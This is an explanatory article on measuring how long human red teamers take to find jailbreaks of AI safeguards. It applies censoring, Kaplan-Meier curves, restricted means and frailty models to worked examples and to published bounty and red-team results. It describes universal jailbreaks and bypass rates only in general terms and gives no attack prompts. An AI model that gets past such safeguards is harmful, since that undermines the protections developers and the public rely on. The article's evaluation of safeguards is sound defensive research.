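# How long human red teamers take to get past AI safeguards: unfinished attempts, survival analysis and heavy tails

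## What a time to bypass is, and why most of them are never observed

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents add safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help. One common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Another is a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous content. To test these safeguards, companies and government institutes ask or pay people, known as red teamers, to attack the system. An attempt that gets past a safeguard, under the test's own rule for success, is a bypass, and the method behind it is usually called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets harmful answers to most or all requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, liken its effect to removing all of the model's safeguards.

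Few developers claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that such jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and that the company aims to make an attacker "spend considerable time and effort" to find one. On that view, the natural measure of a safeguard's strength is the time to bypass, which is the effort one attacker spends before the first bypass.

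Suppose a developer asks ten red teamers to attack one system and records how long each worked and how each attempt ended.

| Red teamer | Hours worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | stopped without a bypass |
| B | 3 | bypass |
| C | 5 | stopped without a bypass |
| D | 8 | bypass |
| E | 10 | stopped without a bypass |
| F | 10 | stopped without a bypass |
| G | 20 | stopped without a bypass |
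| H | 30 | bypass |
| I | 40 | stopped without a bypass |
| J | 40 | stopped without a bypass |

The three people who broke the system took 13.7 hours on average, but that average leaves out I and J, who each worked almost three times as long without succeeding. Averaging all ten rows gives 16.8 hours, which is the average time people spent. Using it as the average time to bypass would treat A, who gave up after two hours, as if A had succeeded at that moment. The developer presumably wants the average of all ten true times to bypass, but seven of those are missing. Some of the seven people might have needed one more hour, and others a year.

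Averages over successes alone do appear in print. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on tests of several safeguard systems at the AI company Anthropic. For an older system they give an average discovery time of 27 self-reported hours, which covers the four universal jailbreaks that red teamers found. The hours of everyone who searched and found none do not enter into it. (They rest their main comparison on finds per query instead, because the systems received different amounts of effort.)

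### Whose time, from when, in what unit, until what

Before analysing times to bypass, researchers have to define four things: what each row of the data represents, when the clock starts, which hours it counts, and what counts as success. Changing any of these definitions can change the measured time several-fold, even if the system stays the same. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, similarly tells readers to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes.

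The unit in the table is a person. If the ten had instead worked in parallel as a team, all starting together, the team would have had its first bypass after three hours on the clock, having worked 29 person-hours, two from A and three from each of the others. Both figures are correct, though the second is almost ten times the first. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents, uses a harmful request as the unit. Attack strategies are ordered in a sequence, and the "time" is the position of the first one that works on that request. The spread in those times reflects differences between requests and can't be used to infer differences between attackers.

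Even when attempts are counted by person, researchers must decide who took part. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. They classed 183 people as active because each had sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Their mean estimate of the total effort, 4,720 hours, comes to about 26 hours per active participant but under 12 per person invited. Someone who sent five queries and left would count as a very short failed attempt if everyone invited were included, but would be excluded from a count of active participants. Times also depend on skill. AISI's times come from experts, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. A time to bypass therefore depends on the attacker as well as the system, and is incomplete if reported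 as a property of the system alone.

A measured time to bypass leaves out any work done before the clock started. AISI compares two tests, six months apart, of how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The earlier one took 10 minutes because the expert could find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. The 10 minutes don't include the hours someone spent discovering the public weakness. This is the right way to count when estimating how long an attacker would need today, but it badly understates how hard it was to find a way through. Experience from earlier work raises the same problem. OpenAI describes outside firms that have tested its models across several launches and have come to know its policies and safeguards, so a clock that starts at their first query on a new model omits most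 of the time they spent learning.

A time to bypass also depends on the unit used to measure it. A red teamer who works three hours on two evenings a week, sends 40 queries an hour and succeeds after four weeks has a time to bypass of 28 days, 24 active hours or 960 queries. Calendar time is easy to record but mostly reflects how busy people are. Active hours are closer to effort but hard to observe. Sharma and colleagues had to infer them from usage logs. They divided time into intervals of fixed length, counted an interval as worked if it contained at least one query, and chose the length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The resulting 90% confidence interval for the total is wide, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the survey answers may overstate the true hours. Queries can be counted exactly from the logs, but the count leaves out time spent thinking between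 them.

Some testers measure effort in money instead of time. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates what an attacker would have to pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers broke two models for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for two others below an estimated $14,000. A dollar figure combines labour and computing costs, but it changes with prices even if the safeguard stays the same.

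The measured time to a bypass probably depends more on the success rule than on anything else. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions and compared each answer with that of a model without safeguards. Nine reports had answers to more than six of the questions with at least half the detail. No report had all ten at that level, and when the standard was similar detail, none had more than five. The programme required all ten, so it had no successes. If it had paid for more than six at half the detail, it would have had nine successes and a set of discovery times to publish. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious finds on their older system when an attack had to answer more than five of eight questions, and four when it had to answer all eight. The time also depends on the subject of the request. Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, puts it at about 10 minutes for some less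 well defended kinds of request.

### Attempts that end too early

Let T be an attacker's time to bypass and C the effort at which the attacker stops or has to stop. The record contains the smaller of T and C, labeled to show which one it is. Red teamer G's entry is "20 hours, stopped", so we know only that T is greater than 20 hours. Statisticians call this a censored attempt.

Clark and colleagues list the ways censoring arises in medicine, and each has a close counterpart in red teaming. A study may end before the patient relapses, just as a bounty programme may close before the red teamer succeeds. Researchers may lose contact with a patient, just as a red teamer may lose interest and stop. Some other event may also make further observation impossible, as when the developer patches the system halfway through an attack.

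A censored attempt is still evidence about a safeguard, and forty hours without success is better evidence than two. That evidence is lost when an organiser keeps only the successful reports, which statisticians call truncation. The table then omits the seven failures, without even a count, and they can't be recovered from the remaining three rows. Information is also lost when an organiser publishes the outcome but not the hours worked. OpenAI states that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, but without the hours they worked, a reader knows only that T exceeds some unstated number.

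The reason for stopping also matters, because standard methods assume that people who stop at a given point were as likely to succeed afterwards as those who carried on. That is reasonable if J stopped because the programme ended, but not if A stopped after two hours because A had no ideas left. In A's case the censoring is informative, meaning that stopping is related to how soon the person would have succeeded.

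### The quantities

The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that an attacker has not yet succeeded after effort t. If 100 similar attackers each put in 10 hours and 30 of them succeed, S(10) is about 0.7. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. OpenAI plots a curve of this kind with effort measured in attempts. For a budget of n attempts, it counts the model as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

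The hazard h(t) is the rate of success at effort t among attackers who have not yet succeeded. It equals f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of T. If 70 attackers are still trying after 10 hours and seven of them succeed during the next hour, the hazard is about 0.1 per hour. The functions h and S determine each other through S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du). When the hazard is a constant λ, this becomes the exponential distribution, S(t) = e^(−λt), under which an attacker who has failed for 50 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started.

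Exposure is the total effort of all attackers, successful or not. In the table it is 168 hours, of which the seven who never succeeded worked 127. (Dividing 168 by the three bypasses gives 56 hours, which estimates the mean time to bypass only if the hazard is constant.)

The mean of T is the area under the whole survival curve, ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt. The median is the effort by which half the attackers have succeeded, where S(t) reaches 0.5. If five attackers succeed after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 85 hours, their mean is 20 hours and their median is 4. If the slowest had needed 850 hours, the mean would be 173 and the median still 4. If that person had quit after 40 hours, the median would still be 4, but nobody could compute the mean. Clark and colleagues say researchers seldom use the mean because most survival data are strongly skewed. A compromise is the restricted mean, which replaces any time above a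 stated limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 10 hours, the five times become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10, and the restricted mean is 5 hours. *Helpful to a Fault* instead uses the area under 1 − S up to the limit, so a larger value means that attackers find jailbreaks sooner.

A distribution has a heavy tail if its survival function S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(λt)·S(t) grows without bound for every λ > 0. Writers use several slightly different definitions. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) collects a number of them and finds that they all compare the tail with an exponential. The paper itself uses a falling hazard as its criterion.

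Two imaginary populations of attackers both have a median time to bypass of 10 hours. In the first, the hazard is constant, and about one attacker in a thousand still has no bypass after 100 hours. In the second, S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10), which could happen if attackers differ widely in skill, and one in eleven still has no bypass after 100 hours. The hazard in the second population is 1/(10 + t), so it falls from 0.1 per hour at the start to 0.01 after 90 hours. The first population has a mean of 14.4 hours. The second is heavy-tailed and has no finite mean. Its restricted mean is 16 hours with a limit of 40 hours, 37 with a limit of 400 and 60 with a limit of 4,000, and it keeps growing as the limit rises. A sample average is still easy to compute, but *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out that it is meaningless when the expected value is not finite. Some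 heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, do have a finite mean.

The two populations would be hard to tell apart in a test of ordinary size. If ten attackers each worked for up to 40 hours, the expected number still without a bypass would be 0.6 under the constant hazard and two under the heavy tail.

### Deadlines and budgets

If everyone works until a deadline at τ hours, a share S(τ) of them will on average end without a bypass, and the share is higher if some quit early. A budget of queries or dollars works the same way, with τ in those units. We should therefore expect censored attempts in any test with a limit, unless every attacker is sure to succeed in time, and more of them when the safeguard is better. Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the strongest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested in more than 1,700 hours of combined work. That total adds up many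 people's time, so it doesn't show that the system takes over 1,700 hours to break, or that any one person tried for close to that long.

A record with no bypass does not show that none exists. *Helpful to a Fault* assigns the value ∞ to a request when no strategy gets past the safeguards within the limit, but a strategy might still succeed beyond it. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the bounty programme for one of their intermediate systems found no attack that got detailed answers to all the target questions. Expert red teamers working outside the programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the same system.

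## Estimating time to bypass from unfinished attempts

The three successful attempts in the ten-person table took 3, 8 and 30 hours. Their mean of 13.7 hours almost certainly underestimates the mean time to bypass, because slow attackers are more likely to run out of time or patience before they succeed, so the recorded successes are mostly quick ones. Statisticians in medicine and engineering already have methods for censored data, and these apply to red teaming with little change.

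### Exposure divided by successes

The simplest method assumes that the hazard is a constant λ, the same for everyone and in every hour. The estimate of λ comes from the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data under each possible value of λ. A person who succeeds after t hours contributes the density λe^(−λt). A person who stops after t hours contributes e^(−λt), the probability of getting that far without a bypass. For the ten people together the product is

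L(λ) = λ³e^(−168λ).

This formula uses only two numbers from the table, the number of bypasses, 3, and the total exposure, 168 hours. Its logarithm, 3 ln λ − 168λ, is greatest where 3/λ = 168, so the estimate of λ is 3/168, or about 0.018 per hour. The estimated mean time to bypass is therefore 168/3 = 56 hours, four times the average for the successful attempts.

With only three bypasses, the interval around the estimate is wide. Under a constant hazard, the number of bypasses in 168 hours of work follows a Poisson distribution with mean 168λ. If that mean were above 8.77, the chance of three or fewer bypasses would be under 2.5%. If it were below 0.619, the chance of three or more would be under 2.5%. Dividing 168 by each of these two means gives a 95% interval for the mean time to bypass of about 19 to 272 hours. The interval would be exact if the organiser had fixed the total effort in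 advance, but here it is approximate because the total depended partly on when people succeeded. The upper end is 14 times the lower, and that ratio would shrink with more bypasses but not with more hours alone.

The method also works when nobody succeeds. The probability of no bypass in 168 total hours of attempts is e^(−168λ), which is below 5% if λ is above 3/168. If all ten red teamers had failed, the organiser could therefore say with 95% confidence that the mean time to bypass is at least 56 hours, but could not set an upper limit.

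All of this assumes a constant hazard. If 168 people had each tried for one hour and three had succeeded, the estimate would still be 56 hours, but there would be no data on any attack after its first hour.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) showed how to estimate the survival function S(t) without assuming its shape. At the time of each bypass, we calculate the share of people still working just before it who do not succeed then. The estimate of S(t) is the product of these shares up to time t.

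| Hours | At work just before | Bypasses | Share remaining | Estimate of S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.762 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.508 |

A had left by the third hour, so nine people were still working when B succeeded. C counts in the first row but not the second. An unfinished attempt doesn't lower the curve, but it makes later drops larger because each bypass then represents a larger fraction of the people still working. H's bypass lowers the curve by a third because only H, I and J were still working.

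An estimated 49% of attackers would therefore have succeeded by 40 hours. Dividing three successes by ten people gives 30%, which is too low because it treats the five who left early as if they had worked for 40 hours and failed. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* describes the same error in medicine, where it makes survival look too high. Dropping the five who left early gives three out of five, or 60%, which is too high. Dropping unfinished cases can cause a very large error. Kaplan and Meier imagine testing 100 items for two years, of which 15 survive, and another 1,000 for only one year, of which 250 survive. Their method estimates that 12.7% of items last two years. Dropping the 250 survivors of the one-year test would give 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result".

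The curve for the ten red teamers ends at 0.508, just above one half, so it shows only that the median is over 40 hours. The constant-hazard model estimates the median at 39 hours. The curve's estimate is undefined past 40 hours because the longest attempt was unfinished, and the true curve could lie anywhere between zero and 0.508 after that point.

Even the part before 40 hours is uncertain. The usual formula for the variance of the estimate is

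S(t)² × Σ d/[n(n − d)],

where n is the number at work before each bypass time and d the number of bypasses at that time. At 40 hours the sum is 1/72 + 1/42 + 1/6, and the standard error comes out at 0.23. A rough 95% interval for the share still without a bypass runs from 6% to 96%. Over four-fifths of the variance comes from the last term, the one bypass among three people. Kaplan and Meier also convert the variance into an effective sample size, the number of people who would give equal precision if nobody left early. For the table at 40 hours it is under five.

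### The restricted mean

Nobody can compute the full mean from a curve that stops at 40 hours, but the restricted mean needs only the area under the curve up to the limit. The curve is at 1 for 3 hours, at 0.889 for 5, at 0.762 for 22 and at 0.508 for the last 10, so the area is

3 + 4.44 + 16.76 + 5.08 = 29.3 hours.

If a developer gave each attacker up to 40 hours, and every attacker kept going until they succeeded or reached the limit, the attackers would work 29.3 hours on average. This average is called the restricted mean. Its standard error is about 5 hours, or 6 with a small-sample correction that Kaplan and Meier suggest. They also advise reporting the survival estimate at the limit next to the restricted mean. This is good advice for safeguards too, because "29.3 hours out of a possible 40, with 51% still without a bypass" is much harder to misread than "29.3 hours" alone.

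Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend the measure for clinical trials because it is valid for any shape of survival curve and is easy to interpret as life expectancy within a stated period. The result depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of 10 hours, the same ten people have a restricted mean of 9.0 hours, so a developer who shortened the test could make an unchanged safeguard look three times weaker to a reader who overlooked the limit. Analysts therefore usually choose the limit beforehand. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a result that allows the limit to depend on the data under mild conditions, but that result applies to large samples.

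### Assuming a shape

To say anything about effort beyond 40 hours, an analyst has to assume a formula for the curve and fit it. The likelihood has the same structure as before, whatever the formula:

L = ∏ f(tᵢ)^δᵢ · S(tᵢ)^(1−δᵢ),

where δᵢ is 1 if person i succeeded and 0 if not.

A common choice is the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k), where b sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. For a red teamer, the hazard might fall because people try their best ideas first, or rise because they learn how the system behaves. For the ten-person table, the best-fitting k is very close to 1, but a 95% likelihood interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.2, so the data are compatible with either a falling or a rising hazard. The estimated mean depends heavily on k. If we set k = 0.5 and fit b, the mean is 306 hours,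 and if we set k = 2 and fit b, it is 35 hours.

In the lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution. Its hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, which would suit a task that nobody can finish in the first few minutes. Both the lognormal and the Weibull with k below 1 have heavy tails.

A cure model adds a group who would never succeed however long they worked. If p is the share of attackers who would eventually succeed and S₁ is their survival function, then

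S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S₁(t),

and the curve levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero. The name comes from cancer research, where the group consists of patients whose disease will not return. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the idea to a 1949 study by Boag of 121 women with breast cancer. The survival curve in his data flattens after about 90 months, and they estimate the cured share at 30%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 48%. A model that Farewell published in 1982 lets personal characteristics affect the two parts separately. As Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, set it out, a logistic regression predicts whether the event will ever happen to someone, and a Weibull regression predicts when, for those to whom it will. Applied to red teaming, the model could allow for a specialist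 in biology being more likely to succeed eventually than a newcomer, yet no faster among those who do succeed.

At 40 hours, someone who will never succeed has the same record as someone who needs another 200 hours. The three models below have parameters chosen to fit the ten-person table well.

| Model | Without a bypass at 40 hours | At 100 hours | At 400 hours | Mean time to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
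| Constant hazard, mean 56 hours | 49% | 17% | 0.1% | 56 hours |
| Heavy tail, S(t) = 1/(1 + t/45) | 53% | 31% | 10% | not finite |
| 40% never succeed, the rest have a constant hazard with mean 28 hours | 54% | 42% | 40% | not finite |

The likelihoods of the three models differ by less than 5%, so the table gives practically no reason to prefer one to another. At 40 hours, their estimates are also within a few percentage points of each other and of the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 51%. At 400 hours, one model implies that almost everyone has succeeded, while another implies that two-fifths never will. A test that ran to 100 hours would be better at ruling out the constant hazard, but it would need many more than ten people to distinguish 31% from 42%.

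This is a known difficulty with cure models. Maller and colleagues explain that when the curve is still falling near the end of the data, a model can hardly distinguish a cured group from failures that will come later, and the likelihood is nearly flat. They call follow-up sufficient if it lasts at least as long as the longest possible time to the event among those who can have it. Their test compares the flat stretch at the end of the curve with the period just before it. In the table, the flat stretch lasts 10 hours, from H's bypass at 30 hours to the end at 40. The test counts earlier bypasses in the 10 hours before H's, from 20 to 30. There are none, so the statistic is zero, its lowest value, and gives no evidence that follow-up was sufficient. If bypasses had been arriving often and then stopped, the flat stretch would be some evidence that no more were coming, but with one bypass every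 10 or 20 hours, a 10-hour gap is ordinary.

Sy and Taylor warn that the model needs long follow-up, large samples and an independent reason to believe that some subjects can never have the event. Radiation can kill every cell of a tumour, which gives a biological reason to expect cures. There is less reason to believe that some attackers can never succeed. A novice with no relevant knowledge might never get past a strong safeguard, but novices can learn, and someone else may publish a method. Kaplan and Meier are cautious about such data. If half a sample died in one day and the other half were alive after 1,000 days, they would report 50% survival at 1,000 days and make no claim about how many survive indefinitely.

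### Comparing two safeguards

Developers often care less about the time to bypass than about whether a new safeguard is better than an old one. Suppose ten other people with similar skills attack an older version of the system. Six succeed, after 1, 4, 6, 12, 15 and 25 hours, and the other four work for 40 hours without a bypass.

The log-rank test compares the two groups at each bypass. If the versions were equally hard, each bypass would be equally likely to come from anyone still working. At 12 hours, for example, four people are still attacking the new version and seven the old one, so the chance that the bypass is of the new version is 4/11, or 0.36. Adding these chances over all nine bypasses gives an expected 4.0 for the new version, compared with the three that occurred. The variance of the difference is the sum of terms such as (4/11) × (7/11), which comes to 2.2. The shortfall of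 1.0 is about 0.7 standard deviations, with a p-value near 0.5. Although half as many people broke the new version as the old one, this result would not be unusual if the two were equally hard.

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, introduced a regression that estimates the size of such a difference. His model gives each person the hazard

h(t) = h₀(t)·e^(βz),

where z is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and h₀ may be any function of time. The quantity e^β is the hazard ratio. Each bypass contributes the probability that it came from the person it did, given who was still at work, and h₀ cancels out of that probability. The regression can also take further variables, such as years of experience, which helps if the two groups of red teamers differ. For the two groups of ten, the estimated hazard ratio is 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 2.5. The new version might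 cut the rate of success by 85% or more than double it.

Because the Cox model lets h₀ take any shape, periods without a bypass don't affect the comparison, and only the order of events matters. If I and J had each worked for 400 hours without success instead of 40, the hazard ratio would stay at 0.62, but the exposure estimate for the new version would rise from 56 hours to 296. The Cox model ignores those extra hours because it allows for the possibility that the old version might also have been impossible to break after the fortieth hour. This is a reasonable precaution in a medical trial with hundreds of deaths, but it loses important information about a safeguard when the main evidence is many hours of work with few bypasses.

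The number of bypasses limits the precision of both methods. Royston and Parmar give the standard calculation for a trial with equal groups, in which researchers need about 510 events (here, bypasses) for a 90% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75 at the 5% level. The number needed is proportional to 1/(ln ratio)², so detecting a halving of the hazard takes about 88. Few red-team exercises are likely to produce that many bypasses, and better safeguards reduce the number further. The p-values are also less trustworthy in small exercises because, as Cox notes, the statistical test is only asymptotic, meaning that its stated error rates hold for large samples.

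Using a single hazard ratio also assumes that the ratio stays constant over time. It would change if, for example, a new classifier stopped every well-known attack but did little against original ones. The new version would then have a much lower hazard than the old one in the first few hours and a similar hazard afterwards, so the estimated ratio would depend on how long the test ran. Differences in skill between attackers can also make the ratio change over time. Royston and Parmar conclude that trials should not rely on the hazard ratio as a general measure, and they propose the difference in restricted means, which is the area between the two survival curves. Up to 40 hours, the restricted mean is 22.3 hours for the old version and 29.3 for the new one, a difference of 7 hours in favour of the new version (95% interval about −7 to 21). This difference is easier to interpret than a hazard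 ratio of 0.62, but no more conclusive. If the hazards are proportional, the Cox analysis can be more efficient when events are rare and most people stop at the deadline.

### When the reason for stopping matters

Every estimate so far assumes that the censoring is not informative. Cox calls his version of this assumption "rather strong". The Kaplan-Meier figure of 49% success by 40 hours corresponds to 4.92 bypasses among the ten people in the table, but only three happened. The other 1.92 are the bypasses expected under this assumption from the five people who quit before the limit: 0.49 from A, 0.43 from C, and 0.33 each from E, F and G.

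If people quit because they are stuck, they would have done worse than those who stayed. Treating the two groups alike makes the estimated curve fall too quickly and the safeguard look weaker than it is. If people leave for better-paid work, the bias probably goes the other way. The most skilled red teamers have the best offers and would have been the most likely to succeed, so their departure makes the safeguard look stronger. An extreme case is someone who finds a bypass and sells it elsewhere, because the organiser's log would show an unfinished attempt.

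The estimate of success by 40 hours depends on what we assume about the five who quit. If they would have succeeded at the same rate as those still working, it is 49%. At half that rate it falls to 41%, and at twice that rate it rises to 61%. Without any assumption about rates, the figure could be anywhere from 30% (three out of ten), if none of the five would have succeeded by 40 hours, to 80% (eight out of ten), if all of them would have. I and J count as failures in either case because they worked the full 40 hours without a bypass.

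The range is narrower early on. At 10 hours only A and C are in doubt, and the limits are 20% and 40%, around a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 24%. The width at any time is the share of people who had already quit without a bypass. These limits are a case of bounds that the statistician Peterson derived. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe them as sharp at each time, so no one can tighten them there without further assumptions. As whole curves they are looser than necessary, since a true survival curve can't always follow a bound from start to finish. They also leave out sampling error, so the range could be quite different for another ten people.

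We can't tell from records of red-teaming attempts whether the time at which someone gives up, C, is independent of the time a bypass would take, T, because each record shows only the earlier of the two. Tsiatis (1975) proved this kind of limit in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, which considers animals exposed to several causes of death, where only the first to strike is observed. For any pattern of such records, however T and C are related, there is a model in which they are independent that produces exactly the same pattern. A perfect fit from a model with independent quitting is therefore no evidence either way about whether quitting is independent. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if we know the pattern exactly.

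He also gave an example of how wrong the usual calculation can be. In it, the probability that T exceeds t and C exceeds c is exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − δtc), where δ controls the dependence between T and C. Applied to red teaming, this describes people who leave because they are stuck, so those who quit later also tend to be better at the task. The true share without a bypass after 10 hours is e^(−1), or 37%, whatever the value of δ. An analyst who assumes independence would underestimate this share even with unlimited data, because the calculation would give exp(−0.1t − δt²/2). At 10 hours, that is 14% with δ = 0.02 and 0.25% with δ = 0.1.

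The analyst needs information beyond the times and outcomes. Kaplan and Meier suggest finding a variable closely related to why people leave, and estimating the curve separately within groups defined by it. An organiser could ask each departing red teamer whether they had ideas left, or record what other work they had on offer. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, under certain conditions, the result of Tsiatis no longer holds when characteristics like these are measured. Those conditions are specific to particular regression models, so the analyst replaces an untestable assumption about quitting with assumptions about how the characteristics affect the times to bypass and to quitting.

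Preventing informative stopping is safer than correcting for it. If an organiser pays by the hour and asks everyone to continue until they achieve a bypass or reach a fixed limit, fewer people will leave early, and each person who stays narrows the worst-case range. When the attacker is a program, the tester fully controls the limit. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many responses a model gives before an unsafe one. It sets the limit for each prompt before any responses are seen, because adjusting it along the way would make stopping depend on how close the model was to failing.

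## How differences between attackers produce heavy tails

Dividing exposure by the number of bypasses gives the mean time to bypass only if every attacker has the same constant hazard. Attackers differ in skill, prior knowledge and the approach they happen to try first. Even if each attacker's hazard stays constant, these differences make the group's hazard fall over time and can give bypass times a heavy tail.

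### Two groups of attackers

Suppose 100 people each attack a system for up to 40 hours, stopping earlier only if they succeed. Five are specialists with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, which gives a mean time to bypass of 10 hours. The other 95 have a constant hazard of 0.0005 per hour, which gives a mean of 2,000 hours. The organiser doesn't know who the specialists are.

A specialist succeeds within the limit with probability 1 − e^(−4), or 98%. For the others the probability is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2%. We should expect 4.9 bypasses from the specialists and 1.9 from everyone else, so the five specialists produce 72% of the 6.8 expected successes. The expected exposure is 3,811 hours, and the specialists work only 49 of them. The public competitions discussed later give evidence of how concentrated successes are in practice.

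An organiser who assumes a constant hazard would divide total hours by total bypasses and get 561 hours per bypass. That is 56 times the specialists' mean, less than a third of the other group's, and far below the 1,900-hour mean for all 100 people. The estimate also changes with the length of the test, even though the people and the safeguard stay the same.

| Limit per person | Expected bypasses | Exposure divided by bypasses |
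|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3.6 | 269 hours |
| 40 hours | 6.8 | 561 hours |
| 400 hours | 22.2 | 1,552 hours |

Extrapolating from the 40-hour test increases the error. A constant hazard with a mean of 561 hours implies that half of all attackers would succeed by 389 hours, but only 22% of this population would.

The group's average hazard falls during the test, even though no individual's hazard changes, because the specialists tend to succeed and leave early. At the start, the average over all 100 people is about 0.0055 per hour. After 40 hours, nearly all the specialists have left, and the average among those still at work is about 0.0006 per hour, a ninefold drop.

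The same thing happens with any mixture of constant hazards. The group hazard at a given moment is the average hazard of the people still trying, and it falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards. This is a special case of a result on death rates that Vaupel and Yashin derive in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*. As long as the people still trying have different hazards, the variance is positive and the group hazard keeps falling. In the example, it drops by about 8% in the first hour.

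A classic example comes from aircraft maintenance. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; reprint of a 1963 paper) examined the times between air conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled times suggested that the failure rate fell the longer a unit ran without failing, as if the equipment improved with use. When Proschan analysed each aircraft separately, he found that each had a constant failure rate, but that the rate differed from plane to plane.

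The blog post *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013) gives a simple check based on Proschan's result. If the units differ, the distribution of pooled times has to curve upwards relative to an exponential. For red-team data, the analyst would plot the logarithm of the Kaplan-Meier estimate against hours worked. A constant hazard gives a straight line, while a mixture gives a curve that starts steep and then flattens.

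Proschan could estimate each plane's failure rate from several intervals between failures, because the air conditioner was repaired each time it failed. Organisers of red-team exercises usually can't do the same for each attacker, because a red teamer has only one first bypass of a given system.

### A continuous range of skill

Attackers presumably don't fall into just two groups. Statisticians call unobserved differences in individuals' hazards frailty. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in this way. In the usual model, each person's hazard is a standard hazard multiplied by a personal factor that stays fixed for life. If the standard hazard is constant, each person has their own constant rate λ.

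The most common choice for the spread of λ across the population is the gamma distribution, with density

g(λ) = b^a · λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ) / Γ(a).

Here a, called the shape, has no units, and b is measured in hours. The average rate is a/b. The variance of the rates divided by the square of their average is 1/a, so when a is small, attackers' rates differ widely.

Someone with rate λ still has no bypass after t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the population gives the survival function of the group:

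S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) g(λ) dλ = b^a / (b + t)^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

The integral is easy because multiplying e^(−bλ) by e^(−λt) only replaces b with b + t, which leaves a gamma density apart from a constant. The same step shows who is left at time t. The rates of the people still trying follow a gamma distribution with the same shape a, but with b + t in place of b. Their average rate, which is the group hazard, is therefore

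h(t) = a/(b + t).

At large t the survival function has a power-law tail, falling like t^(−a), so multiplying the time by ten divides the share still without a bypass by about 10^a. The mean time to bypass is b/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. The heavy-tailed curves in the earlier sections, 1/(1 + t/10) and 1/(1 + t/45), both have a = 1.

The overall mean can be infinite even when every attacker's own mean is finite, because some attackers have rates very close to zero. With a = 1 and b = 10, about 1% of attackers have a personal mean above 1,000 hours, about 0.1% above 10,000 and about 0.01% above 100,000. Attackers become ten times rarer each time the personal mean grows tenfold, so each tenfold range adds about the same amount to the overall mean, roughly 23 hours. Personal means have no upper limit, so these additions sum to infinity.

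The next table compares four populations in which 30% of attackers succeed within 40 hours.

| Population | Median | No bypass at 400 hours | No bypass at 4,000 hours | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attackers | 78 hours | 3% | under 0.01% | 112 hours |
| a = 3, b = 317 | 82 hours | 9% | 0.04% | 158 hours |
| a = 1, b = 93 | 93 hours | 19% | 2% | infinite |
| a = 0.5, b = 38 | 115 hours | 30% | 10% | infinite |

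The medians are fairly close, but the shares of attackers who still haven't succeeded after 4,000 hours differ by orders of magnitude. Data from only the first 40 hours would not show this difference.

Nobody has shown that attackers' rates follow a gamma distribution. Vaupel and Yashin recommend it because it is easy to work with and can take many shapes. They calculated that when the variance of frailty is 2 and half the population is left, a person of average initial frailty has 4 times the group's hazard under a gamma distribution and 2.2 times under a log-normal one. With 5% left, the person has 400 times the group's hazard under the gamma and 7.7 times under the log-normal. Two analysts who agreed about the average and variance of skill could therefore disagree about the tail by a factor of about 50.

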